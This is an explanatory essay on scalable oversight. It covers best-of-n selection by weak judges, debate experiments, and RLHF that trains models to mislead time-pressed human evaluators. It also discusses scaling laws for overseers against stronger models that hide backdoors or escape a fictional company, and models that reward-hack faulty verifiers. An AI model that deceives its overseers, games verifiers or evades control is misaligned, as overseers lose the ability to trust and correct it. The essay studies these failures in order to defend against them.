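Keeping the score and label of each candidate narrows this range, especially if most of the labels go to high-scoring candidates. With 500 labels, this reduced the largest error on the curve up to n = 100 from 14.3 points to 6.0 at the 95th percentile of repeated trials. Fitas proves that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of n, but the number of candidates to generate and score grows in proportion to n.

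A small pilot can miss an error that dominates a large search. Suppose a pilot of 2,240 candidates contains no wrong answer that outscores all the correct ones. If such answers are equally common on every task, their true rate could still be as high as about one in 750 candidates, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about half of all batches of 512 would contain one, and best-of-512 would submit it. A more direct check is to run full batches of 512 on 100 tasks and label only the top-scoring candidate in each batch, which takes 51,200 candidates but only 100 labels.

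## Can selection by a weak judge strengthen oversight of a stronger model?

Recognising good work is often easier than producing it. For example, someone who could never find a proof may still be able to follow one. When it is easier, a weak overseer can ask a stronger model for many answers, keep the best one and get better work than they could have done alone. They can also train the model on the answers they chose, which might improve the answers that nobody checks. "Scalable oversight" is the general name for methods that let less capable people or models supervise more capable ones.

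The argument against using selection to strengthen oversight is that the overseer also keeps answers they wrongly approve of, and a stronger model gives them more convincing mistakes to choose from.

### One overseer with three kinds of error

Suppose an overseer can solve 5% of some tasks, and a stronger model has a 20% chance of solving each one per attempt. The overseer accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the overseer accepts an answer, that answer is correct 69% of the time. Using the model's first answer without checking it would raise success from 5% to 20%, and the overseer's judging adds another 49 percentage points.

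A better model does not necessarily improve on this. If it solves 40% of the tasks but gets 30% of its wrong answers past the overseer, 67% of accepted answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an extreme case in which a verifier rejected 68% of a weaker generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. If that verifier accepts 90% of correct answers in both cases, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.8 with the weaker generator but only by 1.1 with the stronger one.

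The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Suppose the overseer's errors are random, so a wrong answer has a fresh 10% chance of approval each time the overseer reads it. Requiring three approvals cuts that chance to one in 1,000, and 99.5% of accepted answers are then correct.

Now suppose the overseer always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of all wrong answers, and always rejects the rest. The overall error rates are the same as before, so 69% of the answers accepted after a single reading are still correct. Requiring three approvals lowers that share to 65%, because the extra readings remove some correct answers but none of the wrong ones that passed the first time.

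The overseer's errors do the most harm when the generator learns to exploit them. Suppose a developer trains the model on accepted answers, so that after each round it gives answers in the same proportions as those the overseer accepted in the previous round. Each round of training then changes the mix of answers in the same way as requiring one more approval.

| Share of correct answers after | Random errors | Errors on one kind of answer |
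|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 69% | 69% |
| 3 rounds | 99.5% | 65% |
| 10 rounds | >99.9% | 47% |
| 20 rounds | >99.9% | 23% |

In the last column, the overseer's approval rate rises from 26% before training to 93% after one round and 98% after 20. Approval goes up while correctness goes down because the overseer approves the mistake every time but correct answers only 90% of the time. If the overseer approved every correct answer, the share of correct answers would instead rise to 71% and stay there.

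If the mistake initially appears in one answer in 10,000 and the overseer rejects all other wrong answers, more than 99.9% of the answers accepted in the first round are correct. After about 72 rounds, however, the mistake is as common as correct answers. Real training is less predictable, and a model may never produce the mistake that would be rewarded.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

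Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested what happens when best-of-n selects for a judge's approval. The judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. In "consultancy", one model that had read the story argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In "debate", two models argued for opposite answers. The models could quote the story, and a program told the judge which quotations were genuine.

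To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-n sampling. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the most convincing one. All the versions defended the same answer, so the second model was choosing among arguments rather than answers.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
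| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These figures are for arguments chosen from 16 versions. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story itself.

As the arguments became more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Selection had improved the adviser's arguments for wrong answers more than its arguments for correct ones, while in debates it had helped the side with the correct answer more. Taking a majority of several verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy by four percentage points in debates but lowered it by up to half a point with an adviser. This fits the example above, where repeated readings help only if the judge's errors differ between readings.

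Debate's advantage depends partly on the verified quotations. Accuracy fell when the models could argue but not quote, because a model defending a wrong answer could then invent its own version of the story. Khan and colleagues expect that debates on other subjects will need a comparable source of evidence to be useful.

Results on other tasks were less favourable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and either the same model or a weaker one judged. Debate again led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser on every type of task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate improved accuracy little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate lowered accuracy when Gemini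 Pro 1.5 judged its own debates on text questions where it had the same information as the debaters.

In this study, choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made the debaters more persuasive but did not significantly change the judges' accuracy. The debater model itself chose the arguments, so the selection may have been weaker than in the earlier experiment.

An adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time gives much worse advice than a model trying to be right, so Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions with no hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. The judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices, so about 84% of the answers they accepted would be correct, the same as without a judge. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judges caught wrong choices much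 more often, but they also rejected somewhat more correct ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a judge with a single adviser, and that many errors in earlier experiments with human judges arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Letting the judge ask more questions may not solve this, since people in Khan and colleagues' study who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read the transcript.

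The models in both 2024 studies are much weaker than current ones, and the researchers prompted them to argue rather than training them to win. The experiments therefore show how best-of-n affects a judge over a short range, but not what happens when a model has learned from thousands of verdicts by a judge.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes per question, or ten per program, to judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

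For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for the task. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
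|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed. The acceptance rates cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed cannot explain the increase in acceptance. If an overseer accepts 90% of correct programs, acceptance would multiply the odds that a program is correct by 1.9 after training, down from 3.0 before.

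The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests. Some wrong programs passed all of them, although the model had not seen the tests in training. On the reading questions, the trained model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers.

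The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The study is limited because it used models with seven billion parameters, only ten people judged the programs, and all the judges worked under time pressure. Experts with more time would presumably catch more mistakes. But rewards based on quick human judgements are common, and a developer who spot-checks answers under similar time pressure may be misled in the same way.

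### What happens as the gap widens

The experiments so far compare particular judges with particular models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the two sides. They describe oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it, and give each side an Elo rating, the measure used to rank chess players. The overseer wins with probability

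1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)),

where O is the overseer's rating at the game and A is the other side's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a disadvantage of 400 points gives it 9%.

These ratings depend on general ability, which the researchers measure with Chatbot Arena scores. In their model, skill at a game is flat until a player is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. Oversight depends on which side's skill rises faster as general ability increases.

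In debates, more capable models were generally better judges but only about as successful as weaker models when debating. This result covers more judge models than the 2024 experiments did, but judges barely improved on one of the four sets of questions. When the stronger model had to hide a harmful change in a program, its performance improved faster with general ability than the overseer's did. However, more capable models were mainly better at making changes that worked, and their working changes were no harder to detect.

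Engels and colleagues then consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. Against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseer has no advantage and wins half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two overseers has a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of winning, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, it succeeds 56% of the time.

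If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a chain of contests is less likely to succeed than a single one. A single contest across the full gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two contests that each cover half the gap both succeed only 6% of the time.

The estimates for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game, were low:

| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Overseer's success |
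|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from five other players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure, but a judge would succeed 50% of the time by guessing. The estimates also rely on fitted lines, simplified games and models that act as opponents only because they are prompted to. They are more useful for showing that an overseer as capable as the model it oversees still needs an advantage than for predicting real success rates.

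An overseer's success rate is less reassuring when the stronger model gets repeated attempts. An overseer who wins 90% of independent contests has only a 35% chance of winning ten in a row. A system that draws candidates until one passes gives the stronger model these repeated attempts. If control could fail in each contest, the chance of having avoided failure at that win rate halves about every 6.6 contests.

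### Training on a faulty verifier's verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program or a model checks each answer and rewards those it accepts. Many papers from 2025 and 2026 study how the checker's errors affect this training.

If a verifier's errors are random, the effect of training against it depends on Youden's index J, which here is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training improves a model when J is positive and can make it worse when J is negative, in which case more computation does not help. Selection has an accuracy limit even when J is positive. For example, a verifier that accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.4, which in theory is enough for training to keep improving the model. But if the model solves a task 20% of the time, resampling until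 this verifier accepts an answer cannot raise accuracy above 56%.

Several experiments support the view that moderate random noise does little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one model rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. In another study, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of the groups of answers lowered scores by at most two points. But reversing rewards for just 10% of individual answers lowered scores by three to five points, and reversing them for 30% of questions made a Llama model collapse during training, although J was still positive.

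Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* how to correct for random errors if the two error rates are known. One of their methods subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. For the overseer in the example, an accepted answer then gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.8, or 1.125, and a rejected one gets −0.125. The average reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

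The correction assumes that errors do not depend on an answer's content, though Cai and colleagues report that it still helped in tests that broke this assumption. But it cannot fix the error in the right-hand column of the earlier table, because a mistake that the overseer always accepts receives 1.125 every time, which is still more than a correct answer receives on average.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of checker errors by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and introducing faults into an otherwise exact checker. Random errors slowed learning but mostly left the final accuracy about the same. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

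Wrong acceptances that the model could learn to cause had different effects. When the checker accepted answers that were close, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model still did real arithmetic after the word, but its accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 86% under an exact checker, because the model had learned to earn the reward by writing code and making up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

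The false positive rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and even a rare fault could cause a complete collapse. In one comparison, a checker that tolerated errors on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse. A checker that tolerated errors on both sides accepted more wrong answers but caused only a plateau. A one-sided tolerance probably rewards the model for aiming away from the correct answer.

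Models also find faults in verifiers that nobody planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a verifier that had done well on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training steps, its rewards no longer matched a stronger model's judgement. The model being trained had learned to win the verifier's approval with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with long meaningless text. A person would notice such answers at once, but would have more trouble with the unreadable programs that Wen and colleagues found.

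Faults in ordinary tests can be much less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak program tests with training on a strengthened set. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the difference in performance on new tasks stayed within a preset margin. Nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. The models already made these kinds of mistakes before training, and the test faults were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

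Researchers disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. *Rate or Fate?* finds that false positives are often worse at the same J. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also finds that accepting too much does more damage for a given amount of error, but notes that another study found random false negatives more damaging. Counting errors may be the wrong approach, since in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) two repairs to a verifier that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

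*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that model judges' errors are not uniform or independent. The reassuring results for random noise are therefore weak evidence about a person or model judge who keeps approving the same kind of bad argument.

### Protecting a weak judge

An opponent can reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each wrong solution has one faulty step, and the judge approves 99% of sound steps and 10% of faulty ones. If the judge checks all ten steps, they accept about 90% of correct solutions and 9% of wrong ones. Now suppose an opponent names the step most likely to be faulty and always finds the fault if there is one. The judge can then check only that step, accepting 99% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The ratio between the two acceptance rates is the same, but the judge checks a tenth as many steps.

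Even a strong opponent in a debate may know that a conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to a faulty step, because the argument is too long or tangled. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on when debates that repeatedly divide a question into smaller ones remain reliable despite such obfuscated arguments. Dividing a question does not help, however, if the judge always approves a certain kind of faulty step. Two strong models might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues leave out of their debates.

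A judge can also decline uncertain cases. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident, accuracy was 94% on the 65% of questions that remained. If overall accuracy was 88%, it must have been about 77% on the rest, so the judges' confidence helped identify their errors. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge, and with a single adviser, its accuracy was not high even on its most confident verdicts.

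Selection can also weaken this protection. In Wen and colleagues' study, people accepted more of the model's wrong answers to reading questions with 100% confidence after it was trained. For programs, the increase was mainly in wrong answers accepted with 75% confidence, perhaps because people knew the problems were hard. A strict confidence threshold would therefore have helped more with programs than with reading questions.

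The remaining protection is to audit answers with a stricter check that isn't used to choose them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during ordinary training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts. In the example, approval rises both with random errors and with the shared mistake, so an overseer who watches only approval can't tell whether the model is improving.

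An audit can reveal the difference, but one audit at the start may not be enough. When only one answer in 10,000 contains the mistake, an exact check of 50 accepted answers has about a 3% chance of finding it. After 50 rounds of training, about a tenth of accepted answers contain the mistake, and the same audit finds it more than 99% of the time. Most answers are still correct then, so the developer can intervene before the model gets much worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* recommends checking on tasks that the model has not trained on, because results on the training tasks show what the verifier rewarded rather than what the model learned.

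Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training. They check whether some of the answers are actually correct and add a reward based on the results. If this correction outweighs the verifier's pull towards mistakes, mistakes that the verifier accepts become less likely and correct answers become more likely. In experiments that included a language model, checking only some of the answers was enough to achieve both.

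Once an audit guides training or selection, it needs the same scrutiny as the original judge. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that have all learned to mislead the overseer, and an audit independently misses the problem in each one 10% of the time. There is an 88% chance that at least one model will pass the audit, and the developer could then release it. The developer therefore needs a separate set of checks, not used to train or choose models, to evaluate the resulting model.
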